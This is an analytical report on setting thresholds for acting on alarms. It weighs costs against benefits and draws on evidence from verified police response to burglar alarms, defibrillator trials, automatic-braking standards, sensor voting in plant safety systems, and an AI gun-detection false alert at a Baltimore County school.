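Sending two armed officers is only one possible response. Private guards in Salt Lake City charged $35 a visit, and Blackstone and colleagues report that such companies usually arrive within 6 to 15 minutes. For far less, an employee at the monitoring company can look at the footage again or phone the site. In a graded response, each action has its own L and G and therefore its own threshold.

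When several actions are available, it is useful to compare each one with the next milder one, asking how much more the stronger action loses if the alarm is false and how much more it gains if the alarm is real. The figures below are for a burglar alarm, and all are invented except the guard's fee. The cost of sending police includes an allowance for delayed calls and wrongful confrontations.

| Step up to | Extra loss if false | Extra gain if real | Threshold |
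|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the footage again | $1 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Phone the site | $5 | $1,000 | 0.5% |
| Send an unarmed guard | $35 | $1,000 | 3.4% |
| Send armed police | $300 | $2,000 | 13% |

The thresholds should rise from one row to the next. If they don't, some action is never the best choice, and the operator can drop it. For example, if a guard cost $500 and the police cost the same as before, sending the guard would make sense only at probabilities that already justified sending the police.

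A mild action also changes the probability that an alarm is real. When an employee checks an alarm, that probability falls below every threshold if the footage shows a cat and rises above all of them if it shows a man with a crowbar. An agency can therefore tolerate a detector with very low precision if someone checks each flag first. At the transit agency with 10,000 cameras, about one flag in 8,100 showed a real gun. If checking an image costs $1, the agency pays about $8,100 for each gun it finds, slightly less than Salt Lake City's police paid for each valid alarm. If it sent officers to every flag, they would find about 8,100 innocent people or empty platforms for every person with a gun.

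Graded response works less well when minutes matter, because the last step becomes less useful while somebody tries the earlier ones. Some steps are also wrong for some events. An unarmed guard can reasonably check a warehouse, but one sent towards a suspected gunman could become another victim. For a suspected gun, a department might send a patrol car towards the site while someone examines the image, and let the officers approach anyone only after that check, so that a false alarm mostly results in a short, unnecessary drive.

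### The alarm industry's scoring standard

The American alarm industry has a common scale, AVS-01, that police could use in this way. It applies to alarms that may indicate an intruder. The Monitoring Association, a trade body for alarm monitoring companies, began work on it in 2020, and the American National Standards Institute accredited it in January 2023, according to SDM's *TMA-AVS-01 Alarm Validation Standard Obtains ANSI Accreditation* (2023). The association's reference card, *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* (2024), sets out five levels.

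| Level | What the monitoring company tells the dispatcher |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because no call for service is needed |
| 1 | An alarm, with little or no further information |
| 2 | Someone is there, or very probably there, with unknown intent |
| 3 | A confirmed threat to property |
| 4 | A confirmed threat to life |

Every alarm starts at Level 1, and an employee raises or lowers it as evidence comes in. If the owner answers the phone and gives the right password, the alarm would normally drop to 0. Verkada's *Understanding AVS-01* says that sound or presence sensors will rarely take an alarm past Level 2 and that only live video lets staff reach the top levels quickly and accurately. Verkada sells video systems, but the claim is plausible, since staff can seldom tell a burglar from someone who works there by sound alone.

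A dispatcher can't tell from Level 2 whether one such call in three is a crime or one in 30, because the levels are not probabilities. The levels also combine the probability of a crime with what is at stake, which the threshold rule keeps separate. Going from Level 2 to Level 3 mainly makes a crime more probable, while going from Level 3 to Level 4 mainly raises the stakes. A police department could use the scale better by recording what officers find at each level, calculating the share of calls that are real crimes, and comparing that share with a threshold for each response. A city might then find that Level 2 calls justify sending a patrol car by day but not on a busy Saturday night, when delaying other calls does more harm.

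There seem to be no public figures for adoption of AVS-01 in 2026. The Monitoring Association revised the standard in December 2024 (*ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard*). Delivering the levels electronically has been a weak point. Monitoring companies can send alarms straight to a dispatch center's computer, and a 2021 version of the message format has fields for the AVS-01 levels. In its guidelines for these messages, The Monitoring Association (2023) said that this version still needed software work by the monitoring companies, the dispatch centers and the message service, and had no scheduled date. Companies were to send the level in a follow-up message, at first in the 2016 format, and to continue doing so once the 2021 version was in use. A level helps only if the dispatcher sees it and the police department has decided how to respond to it, so the number of monitoring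 companies that assign levels would overstate how much the standard affects police work.

### Defibrillators that wait longer

Some detectors act without human approval. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, usually placed under the skin of the chest, monitors the heartbeat of someone at risk of sudden death. When it detects a dangerously fast rhythm in the heart's lower chambers, it uses rapid pacing or an electric shock to try to stop the rhythm. Fast rhythms from the upper chambers are usually less dangerous but can look similar. When the device treats one of them, doctors call the treatment "inappropriate", the equivalent of a false alarm.

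Doctors used to set these devices to act early. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they knew this caused more inappropriate shocks but thought rapid treatment was necessary to prevent deaths. In 2012 the MADIT-RIT trial tested that belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to three different settings.

| Group | When the device acted | Inappropriate therapy | Deaths from any cause |
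|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | (comparison) | (comparison) |
| High rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 79% lower | 55% lower |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170 to 199, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 76% lower | 44% lower |

Each percentage compares a group's risk at any given time with that of the conventional group. The fall in inappropriate therapy was very unlikely to be due to chance in both groups. The effect on deaths is much less certain. For the high-rate group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction in the risk of death runs from 15 to 76 percent. For the delayed group, the interval includes the possibility of no effect.

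Two things could explain why fewer patients died when their devices acted less often. First, L may have been larger than doctors thought. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* cites an analysis of an earlier trial in which patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death, and it lists ways a shock can harm the heart. That analysis proves little by itself, because sicker patients may have received more shocks. Second, G may have been smaller. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) notes that appropriate treatments also fell in the trial, without more harm to patients. This suggests that many slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves, so treating them achieves little even when the device detects them correctly.

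The same summary calls the results hypothesis-generating. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, a follow-up analysis by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, began from the fact that the cause of the fall in deaths was still not fully understood. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, paid for the trial. Other studies support the trial's more modest conclusion that waiting is safe. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes ADVANCE III, a randomized trial in which devices gave fewer inappropriate shocks, with no more fainting, when they needed 30 fast beats out of 40 before acting rather than 18 out of 24. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports on a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices acted only above 220 beats a minute. About 1.9 percent had symptoms from slower dangerous rhythms that the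 device left untreated, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting.

In an editorial on MADIT-RIT, quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff concluded that doctors should wait for certainty before treating. He accepted that this would mean "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but still expected better survival. Doctors seem to have followed the advice. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that, with modern settings, 7 percent of patients receive inappropriate shocks over four years.

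Only part of this transfers to a school or a police department. A defibrillator has one patient, who is harmed by both kinds of error, so the trial could compare settings by counting deaths from any cause. With police alarms, a burglary victim gains from a quick response while someone across town waits longer for help, and nobody has randomized cities to different thresholds. Waiting also worked partly because many of the dangerous rhythms stopped on their own. A person carrying a gun into a school may not stop, so a 60-second delay borrowed from MADIT-RIT could be disastrous there. The broader lesson still applies, because the medical profession had misjudged the harms and benefits of its settings, and it took a trial that measured outcomes, not just detections, to correct the mistake.

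### Cars that brake for nothing

Automatic emergency braking has even less time, and its false alarms endanger other people. If a car brakes hard for a shadow, the car behind may hit it. But a system tuned to avoid every needless stop will sometimes fail to stop for a pedestrian.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a US safety standard for these systems in 2024 that includes tests for both errors. In the tests for missed braking, the car must avoid touching pedestrian dummies and a stopped, slower or braking vehicle ahead. The tests with a stopped vehicle run at up to 80 km/h when the driver does nothing and up to 100 km/h when the driver brakes too gently. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark.

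The tests for needless braking are much narrower. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets two. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. Both take place in daylight at 80 km/h, and the system must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, to any braking by the driver. The standard also rules out testing under bridges, gantries or overhead signs.

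These tests can catch an obvious fault, but they can't measure a false positive rate. Ten passes between the parked vehicles without needless braking would still be consistent with needless braking on one pass in four. Even 1,000 such passes would be consistent with a rate of 0.3 percent, which is too high for someone who passes parked cars every day. A manufacturer could meet the missed-braking tests by making its system brake on weaker evidence, and the two false-activation tests might not detect the extra needless braking. The incentive to do this is stronger at higher speeds, because the car has to begin braking when the obstacle is farther away and harder to identify.

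On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic emergency braking standard, two years longer than before, and asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the delay unnecessary and said it endangers everyone on the road. Almost all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, so the delay would lead to more deaths only to the extent that the stricter standard would have saved more lives than today's systems do. That difference depends partly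 on how often cars brake needlessly, and the agency is only now requesting data on this.

Investigations after cars are sold provide some of the information that tests leave out. In 2022, after about 300 reports, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking by Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, which it closed in July 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) lists 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had changed its software in early 2022 to reduce the problem. The decline in reports probably reflects a real improvement, although owners may also have stopped reporting something they had got used to. The 19 reports in 2025 amount to about one for every 37,000 cars, but that rate is certainly too low, because many drivers whose cars brake for no reason never tell the government.

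NHTSA's other reason concerned severity. It found that the cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough to cause a collision with the vehicle behind, so it judged that L in the threshold rule was small, in addition to false braking being rare. The braking standard also limits severity, by capping how hard a car may brake by mistake and requiring a warning to the driver before the car brakes for an obstacle. The harm from a mistaken police response is easier to limit than the harm from a mistaken defibrillator shock, which can't be undone. A dispatcher can recall a car or tell officers to observe before they approach.

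### Whether lives can be weighed against nuisance

Many people object to the whole calculation. A school board member might say that it is indecent to weigh a child's life against the nuisance of a needless lockdown. If the child's life matters infinitely more, G is infinite, the threshold is zero, and the school should respond in full to every flag.

But false alarms also injure people. Officers with drawn guns may shoot someone, a driver may hit a car that has braked for nothing, and a patient may die after an unnecessary shock. Someone at another address may also die while responders are at a false alarm. These are the same kinds of harm the detector is meant to prevent. In MADIT-RIT, both missed events and false alarms could kill, and the settings that looked more cautious were associated with more deaths.

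Any threshold t implies that G is (1 − t)/t times L, even if nobody chose that ratio. A school that locks down at a 2 percent chance of a gun, and not below it, is treating a real gun as 49 times as important as a needless lockdown. Salt Lake City answered every alarm in 2000, in effect judging one valid response to be worth at least 146 wasted ones, though nobody seems to have voted on that figure. A vendor's engineer who sets a default cut-off of 0.8 chooses a ratio for every customer, and an auditor may find that no one knows what it is.

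The objection is partly right, because some harms may be unacceptable whatever the totals. For example, a city can decide that officers must never confront anyone at gunpoint on a 1 percent chance. This sets a minimum threshold for that action, and the thresholds for other actions can still follow the rule.

People who disagree about the exact ratio of G to L can often agree on a range. If G is between 20 and 500 times L, the threshold is between 0.2 and 4.8 percent. Whichever ratio in that range is correct, the action is justified for an alarm with a 10 percent chance of being real but not for one with a 0.05 percent chance.

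## Requiring independent evidence before acting

An alarm that is too weak to justify sending police may still justify looking for better evidence. Under verified response policies for burglar alarms, police do not respond until a person, a camera or another accepted source has found signs of a crime. The alarm company or its customer has to supply that evidence.

### What police accept

Salt Lake City has one of the strictest versions of this requirement. Under the ordinance published by the Salt Lake City Police Department, a private guard must confirm an attempted or actual crime at the site before an officer will go. According to *The False Alarm Solution*, the department's account of the policy's first months, police trained guards to observe and report, and told them not to enter buildings or try to catch anyone. If a guard finds an open door or a broken window, police treat the call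 as a possible burglary in progress and give it top priority.

Other departments accept more kinds of evidence. Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response Works in Our Cities*, a paper that eleven police departments endorsed in 2004, mentions video cameras with two-way sound as an alternative to a guard. Some departments respond if sensors trip in two different zones of a building, and others announce the alarm over the radio and let officers decide whether to respond. Seattle's police accept audio, video or an eyewitness account as evidence of a break-in, but refuse calls based on sensors alone. British police chiefs announced in 2012 that they would respond only to confirmed alarms. According to Blackstone and colleagues, a second activation that indicates movement inside the building counts as confirmation there.

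American versions of the policy generally exempt robbery, panic and duress alarms, although nearly all of these are false too. They make up only about a tenth of alarm responses, according to the 2004 police paper. Responding to a real one does much more good because someone may be in danger. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing considers it unrealistic to seek more evidence first, and phoning a shop during a robbery could also put the clerk at risk. For similar reasons, Salt Lake City exempts gun dealers, and San Jose, California, exempted banks, airports and gun shops.

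### From Las Vegas to Seattle

Las Vegas police introduced verified response in 1991 and cut their alarm responses by 90 percent, according to American City & County's *Salt Lake Police Cut False Alarms By 90 Percent*. Salt Lake City was the first to put the policy into law. The alarm industry took out newspaper advertisements against the ordinance, but the council approved it by 4 votes to 2 in September 2000, and it took effect that December.

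The policy has spread slowly. The 2004 police paper lists 21 American and two Canadian jurisdictions that had adopted it, and Blackstone and colleagues counted 33 in North America by 2020. Keefer (2024), in *Some Cities Are Requiring Alarm Verification for Response*, calls Seattle only the 19th of 18,000 American police agencies to adopt it. The police list was already longer than that 20 years earlier, so Keefer, who works for the Security Industry Alarm Coalition, probably left out agencies that had dropped the policy. He names eleven that had dropped it, including Dallas and San Jose.

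Dallas applied its verified response policy only to businesses, starting in early 2006. *Dallas Repeals Verified Response Policy* (2007), a Dallas Morning News report reprinted by SecurityInfoWatch, gives the city staff's results. Burglar alarm calls fell by 45 percent, $1.56 million worth of officers' time went to other work, and business burglaries fell by 0.6 percent. The local alarm association said that business burglaries had risen by 3 percent in 2006, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Verified Response in Dallas Receives Mixed Response*. The two burglary figures cover slightly different periods, and burglary often changes by either amount from one year to the next.

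The Dallas council repealed the policy in September 2007 by 11 votes to 4, against the police chief's advice. In Security Systems News' *Dallas resumes response*, Mayor Tom Leppert said that smaller businesses disliked the policy, that it sent the wrong message when the city wanted to attract employers, and that the city had not been responsive enough in some cases. Some owners had gone to check their own alarms, and SDM reports that one of them shot and critically injured an alleged burglar. A council member who voted for repeal admitted that officers would not arrive any faster than before. The council acted on business owners' complaints and fears rather than a measured rise in crime, but the shooting illustrates a real danger that owners may answer alarms themselves if neither police nor guards do.

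San Jose, by contrast, adopted verified response in January 2012 because budget cuts had shrunk its police department (*San Jose Police Reduce Alarm Response*, 2012). A police spokesman told CBS News (2012) that of the roughly 12,500 alarms officers investigated in 2010, fewer than 1 percent were real and two led to arrests. The department later went back to answering every alarm. Wolfe (2019), in *San Jose, Calif. Drops Verified Response Program After Spike in Burglaries*, quotes a memo in which the police chief said this was because the department was rebuilding and burglaries were rising. The city expected 17 percent more burglaries that year.

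The policy had been in force for more than six years by then, so it is unlikely to have caused a sudden rise by itself. The rise would also have made alarms only slightly more reliable. If 1 percent of alarms were real before, 17 percent more burglaries would raise that to about 1.2 percent. Having more officers is a better reason, because each false alarm then leaves more of them free for other calls. Margulies (2025), in *Seattle's Lesson on Verified Response*, attributes the repeals in Dallas, Madison and San Jose to opposition from businesses and homeowners, an explanation that fits Dallas better than San Jose.

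Seattle adopted verified response on October 1, 2024. Bosch reports that the department had about 930 fully trained officers, its fewest since 1991, and that the interim chief gave alarm companies less than three weeks' notice. Keefer told Bosch that guard companies could not take on thousands of customers in that time and that large buildings would have to pay a lot for new equipment. He also pointed to people asleep at home. They usually set their systems to "stay" mode, which leaves only the door and window sensors on, so a door sensor that trips at 2 a.m. no longer brings a patrol car. This objection is serious because a burglary is most dangerous when someone is home, but residents who wake up can press a panic button or call 911, and police will respond to either.

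Keefer would require evidence only from customers with repeated false alarms. Los Angeles adopted a similar policy, suspending police response after two false alarms in a year and then requiring verification. It also raised its fines, and in 2005 its alarm calls fell by about half, a much smaller reduction than in Las Vegas. According to the 2004 police paper, 60 to 80 percent of activations in Seattle and two other cities came from premises with only one or two false alarms a year, which such a rule would mostly not affect.

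There seem to be no public figures on Seattle's alarm calls since the change. Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026) reports 1,571 fewer burglaries in 2025 than in 2024, a fall of 18 percent. Overall crime also fell by 18 percent, and Axios' *Early 2025 data shows crime dropping in Seattle* (2025) describes a decline across the surrounding county. Car theft fell by 24 percent and thefts from cars by 7 percent, though burglar alarms have little effect on either. The fall in burglary is therefore not evidence that the policy worked. Burglary did not surge, but a smaller effect would be hard to see. Seattle had roughly 8,700 burglaries in 2024, and alarm calls led police to at most 520 crimes in 2023, so even a large change in how police handle alarms would affect only a small part of the total.

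### What the policy did in Salt Lake City

The most careful evaluation is the synthetic-control study by Blackstone and colleagues. They weighted nine cities without the policy so that the weighted average matched Salt Lake City's population, income, unemployment and police numbers, and its alarm responses and burglaries in 1998 and 2000. Asheville, North Carolina, has 56 percent of the weight in the average for alarms, while Evansville, Indiana, has 41 percent and Stockton, California, 27 percent in a separate average for burglaries. After 2000, Salt Lake City had on average 8,253 fewer alarm responses a year than the weighted average, equal to 87 percent of its 2000 total, in addition to the 560 fewer burglaries (26 percent) already mentioned.

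The 87 percent figure is believable but unsurprising, since the city had stopped answering most alarms. The estimate of 560 fewer burglaries is far less certain. Burglaries had already fallen from 2,831 in 1998 to 2,169 in 2000, before the policy. They then rose to 2,209 in 2001 and 2,512 in 2002, and did not fall below the 2000 level until 2007. The estimate therefore depends largely on what happened in the comparison cities. Stockton, one of those cities, cut its police force and filed for bankruptcy in 2012, so it is a doubtful guide to what would have happened in Salt Lake City without the policy.

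To test the method, Blackstone and colleagues repeated it for each of the other nine cities as if that city had adopted the policy in 2001. Leawood, Kansas, showed a larger burglary gap than Salt Lake City. They treat Leawood as an outlier because its gap was also large before 2001. But with only ten cities, Salt Lake City would have the largest gap one time in ten by chance. Using other statistical models, they estimated that burglaries fell by 7 to 23 percent.

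The timing doesn't fit well with Blackstone and colleagues' suggestion that faster police response discouraged burglars either. Response times to the most urgent calls fell sharply only in 2002, when burglaries rose by 14 percent. The police department initially reported that these times fell from five minutes to three within nine months, but the annual figures show a fall of less than a minute in 2001, from just over 12 minutes. Two other changes, neither of them part of requiring evidence, would also have reduced false alarms. The city began fining owners for their first false alarm instead of their fifth, and it issued 62 percent fewer new alarm permits in the five years after 2000 than in the five years before.

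*Verified Response Law Isn't Working* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2006), by Bill LaRochelle, who worked for an alarm company, argues that the policy failed in Salt Lake City because property crimes rose from 15,530 in 2000 to 15,859 in 2005 while falling nationally. That is a rise of 2 percent, and most property crimes are thefts that a burglar alarm would not detect. Burglaries barely changed, from 2,169 to 2,172. Police also counted selectively. They removed shoplifting and other thefts from the burglaries recorded for 2001, then reported a fall of 1.9 percent. The comparison is fair only if they corrected the 2000 figures in the same way. Overall, there is little evidence that verified response raised burglary in Salt Lake City, and only weak evidence that it lowered it.

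Results elsewhere varied enormously. Blackstone and colleagues collected false alarm counts from eight cities.

| City | Year before | Latest count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, WI | 16,343 | 530 | −97% |
| Salt Lake City, UT | 9,439 | 803 | −92% |
| Burien, WA | 1,041 | 119 | −89% |
| Dallas, TX | 57,307 | 31,358 | −45% |
| Breckenridge, CO | 738 | 562 | −24% |
| Lakewood, CO | 7,111 | 5,979 | −16% |
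| Aurora, CO | 14,311 | 13,180 | −8% |
| Broomfield, CO | 2,508 | 2,334 | −7% |

The latest count is for the second year after the change, except in Dallas, where it is for the first. In Broomfield, officers could still answer unconfirmed alarms when they had time, and the city seldom fined anyone. Both Broomfield and Lakewood had endorsed the 2004 paper, which promised reductions of 69 to 90 percent. If a city announces verified response but lets officers still answer unconfirmed alarms, its results will probably be closer to Broomfield's than to Milwaukee's.

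The industry also has an example of success without the policy in Sandy City, near Salt Lake City, where police answer every alarm. They met alarm companies each month to compare false alarm counts, and by 2006 each system averaged 0.27 false alarms a year, according to Security Sales & Integration's *A Clear-Eyed View in Salt Lake City* (2007). Salt Lake City had averaged 0.74 in 1999. But at that 2006 rate, Sandy City's 5,100 systems would still have produced nearly 1,400 false alarms a year, while police in Salt Lake City, with almost twice the population, answered about 800 alarms in 2002.

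### Whether real burglaries went unanswered

The Salt Lake City Police Department recorded 64 valid alarms in 2000, 5 in 2001, and no more than 10 in any year from then through 2007. If burglars were still setting off alarms as often as before, police were missing more than 50 real alarms a year.

An early report, Security Sales & Integration's *False Alarms Drop 88% in Salt Lake City*, suggests otherwise. It lists what prompted guards to request police in the policy's first three months.

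| Month | Burglaries | Doors left open by users |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 3 | 0 |
| January 2001 | 10 | 11 |
| February 2001 | 2 | 5 |

Of the 31 requests, 15 involved a burglary. January and February alone had 12 of these burglaries, yet the annual table has only 5 valid alarms for all of 2001. The table must omit most of the burglaries that guards discovered, perhaps because the police record a guard's call as a burglary in progress and not as an alarm. Blackstone and colleagues say the responses still in the table were mostly to false panic, robbery and duress alarms, which fits this explanation.

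Fifteen burglaries in three months is a pace of 60 a year, almost the same as the average of 61 valid alarms a year in the three years before the policy. With so few events, though, the true rate could be anywhere from 34 to 99 a year, and the share of guards' requests that were real could be anywhere from 30 to 67 percent. The two counts also measure different things. Before the policy, a valid alarm was one that led to a police report of any kind, and the department says that only a few of the 23 reports in 1999 were for burglaries. Guards may therefore have found more burglaries than officers used to, possibly because they arrived sooner. The arrest figures are also inconclusive, with six arrests from guards' requests in about nine months and five from alarms in all of 1999.

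None of these figures covers burglaries that the guards missed. A guard who stays outside may not notice a forced window at the back, and some customers may have had no guard at all. Penalties could also discourage guards and alarm companies from reporting doubtful cases. In 2003 an alarm company manager reported a break-in at a school, and the city charged him with making a false alarm, an offence that carried up to six months in jail. A judge dismissed the case. To find out how many burglaries went unanswered, the city would have to check, for every burglary later reported at a building with an alarm, whether the alarm had gone off and whether anyone had confirmed it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

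### How much a second check adds

A second check can help a lot or hardly at all, depending mainly on how often it rejects the first detector's false alarms. Suppose a detector raises 10,000 alarms, of which 100 are real, so its precision is 1 percent. The table compares two checks that each recognise 90 percent of the real events.

| Check | Real alarms passed | False alarms passed | Precision |
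|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Wrongly passes 2% of false alarms | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Wrongly passes 50% of false alarms | 90 | 4,950 | 1.8% |

The odds form gives the same results. The first check multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by 0.9 / 0.02, or 45, and the second multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. Either check also loses a tenth of the real events that the detector caught, so if the detector has a hit rate of 90 percent, the whole system catches only 81 percent.

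Whether to accept that loss depends on how likely a rejected alarm is to be real. The better check rejects 9,712 alarms, 10 of them real, so a rejected alarm has about a 1 in 970 chance of being real. If the probability threshold for an action is lower than that, the operator should act whether or not the check finds anything, so the check is useless for that decision.

A phone call is a weak check on an alarm. Trying a second number cuts false dispatches by 25 to 40 percent, and Security Sales & Integration's *Seattle ECV Policy Cuts False Alarm Dispatches by 26%* reports a similar result for Seattle's earlier two-call rule. Even if the second call never screened out a real alarm, it would raise precision from 1 percent to only 1.3 to 1.7 percent. The 2004 police paper calls it a filter rather than verification. The second call is still worth making because it costs almost nothing and a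 burglar who answers is unlikely to know the password.

Listening in is better, but most of the resulting alarms are still false. In audio verification, a sensor trips and an employee then listens to live sound from the building. According to figures the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing collected from four police forces, 80 percent of these alarms were false in London, 82 percent in Salt Lake City, 92 percent in Burien and 96 percent in Fremont, California. If 1 percent of alarms were real before anyone listened, listening multiplied the odds that an alarm was real by about 22 in Salt Lake City and about 4 in Fremont. On the same assumption, the guards' requests in Salt Lake City's first three months imply a factor of about 93. These comparisons are rough, because businesses that buy audio systems may have more burglaries than other customers, and the figures are about 20 years old. Seattle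 accepts audio as evidence, so many of its confirmed alarms may still be false.

### Voting and shared causes of error

Engineers who design safety systems for chemical plants have long had to balance the same two errors. If the pressure in a tank gets too high, an automatic system shuts the process down. A needless shutdown, called a spurious trip, wastes money and can itself be dangerous, while a failure to shut down may lead to an explosion. One common solution is two-out-of-three voting, in which three sensors measure the pressure and the plant shuts down if at least two read too high.

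Suppose that, on any one occasion, each sensor has a 1 percent chance of reading high when the pressure is normal and a 1 percent chance of missing a dangerous pressure. If the sensors err independently, the results are as follows.

| Rule for shutting down | Needless trips | Failures to trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

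Requiring two sensors to agree nearly eliminates needless trips but doubles the failures to trip when needed. Verified response works the same way, because police hear of a burglary only if both the sensor and the guard detect it. With three sensors, any two of which can trip the plant, a single faulty sensor can neither cause a needless trip nor prevent a needed one, so both errors become rare. A given pair errs together once in 10,000 occasions, and there are three pairs, so each kind of error occurs on 0.03 percent of occasions.

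Real sensors don't err independently. One technician may calibrate all three wrongly, or ice may block a pipe they share. If one error in ten has a cause that affects all three sensors, each kind of system failure happens about 0.12 percent of the time, four times as often as in the table. Extra sensors of the same kind can't bring that rate below 0.1 percent. Engineers therefore try to combine sensors of different types, from different makers, connected in different places.

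The two-sensor rule for burglar alarms is good at rejecting false alarms caused by an insect on a lens or a faulty contact, but it passes many of those that people cause by mistake. An employee who forgets the code trips the contact on the front door and then the motion detector in the hall, just as a burglar would. A guard or a camera adds a different kind of evidence.

Two AI models that read the same image can also make the same mistake. If the picture is dark and an umbrella looks like a rifle, both may classify it as a rifle, especially if their developers trained them on similar photographs. The transit agency's 10,000 cameras produce 36,500 false flags and 4.5 true ones a year. If the agency adds a second model that recognises 90 percent of real guns and passes only 2 percent of the first model's false flags, about one remaining flag in 180 will be true. If the second model passes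 half of the false flags, about one in 4,500 will be true.

A vendor may report that the second model wrongly flags only one ordinary image in 1,000. That figure is of little use here, because the only ordinary images the second model will see are those the first has already wrongly flagged. The buyer should run the first model's past false flags through the second and count how many it passes. Even if the second model rejected all of 300 such flags, by the rule of three it might still pass as many as 1 percent of them in use. The buyer should also test the second model on real or staged guns that the first one found, since it may reject some of those too.

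Different evidence usually helps more than running another model on the same image. An apparent rifle may turn out to be an umbrella when seen from another angle, or by the same camera two seconds later, after the person has moved. A human reviewer has knowledge that the models lack, but sees the same image, which may be dark, and also makes mistakes.

### When checking takes too long

The harm from a delay depends on how quickly the response loses its value. With G and L defined as in the threshold rule, answering all 10,000 alarms at once gains 100 G and loses 9,900 L. If waiting does no harm and the check uses no resources, using the better check first gains 90 G and loses 198 L, so checking first is better as long as G is less than about 970 times L.

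If waiting halves what the response can achieve, checking first gains only 45 G, and the limit falls to about 176 times L. If a late response achieves nothing, the check is worthless, and the operator must decide whether to act on the first alarm alone.

Burglar alarms were an easy case for requiring a check first because police were already slow to respond. Blackstone and colleagues report that in Southern California, where police took hours to reach an alarm, private guards arrived within 15 minutes on average. If the guards found a burglary, police came within another ten minutes. The check made the response to real burglaries much faster because confirmed calls no longer waited behind false ones. A department that reaches every alarm in five minutes would lose time by waiting for a guard. A rural department with no guard company nearby might too, although police in such places also tend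 to be slow.

A car travelling at 80 km/h covers 22 metres every second, so any additional check on automatic braking has to come from another sensor or program in the car and finish within a fraction of a second.

Someone also has to decide what happens if the check produces no answer in time. Plant engineers often count a broken sensor as a vote to shut down, because they fear an explosion more than a lost day's production. A school could likewise send an alarm through if no reviewer responds within 30 seconds. That protects against an absent reviewer but lets unchecked alarms through. With the better check above, if 5 percent of alarms timed out and went straight to the police, precision would fall from 31 percent to about 12 percent.

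## Making human confirmation reliable

A human check can prevent a mistaken police response only if its result reaches everyone who might call the police. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, staff correctly rejected an AI gun alert within two minutes, but armed officers still came.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that checks footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's monitoring staff review flags that score above a set threshold and pass some of them to the school district (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its safety office then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts, but only "for awareness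 purposes".

On the evening of October 20, 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. The software flagged his hand and the object in it, with a 90 percent probability of a gun according to the complaint the students later filed. Omnilert's staff passed on the alert, which reached the district at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a representative of the county police had reviewed and cancelled it.

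The principal had not noticed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17. School was over, so the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol car arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts what the complaint says happened next. At least six cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

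The police had 17 minutes after the cancellation to find out about it. Their own representative had helped cancel the alert, so the department already had the information that would have stopped the response, but the officers who drove to the school did not have it.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published its investigation in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, it found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it as a text message on a phone, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that someone who zoomed in this way could miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

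Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but nobody could produce attendance logs. The district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had trained nobody individually. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year.

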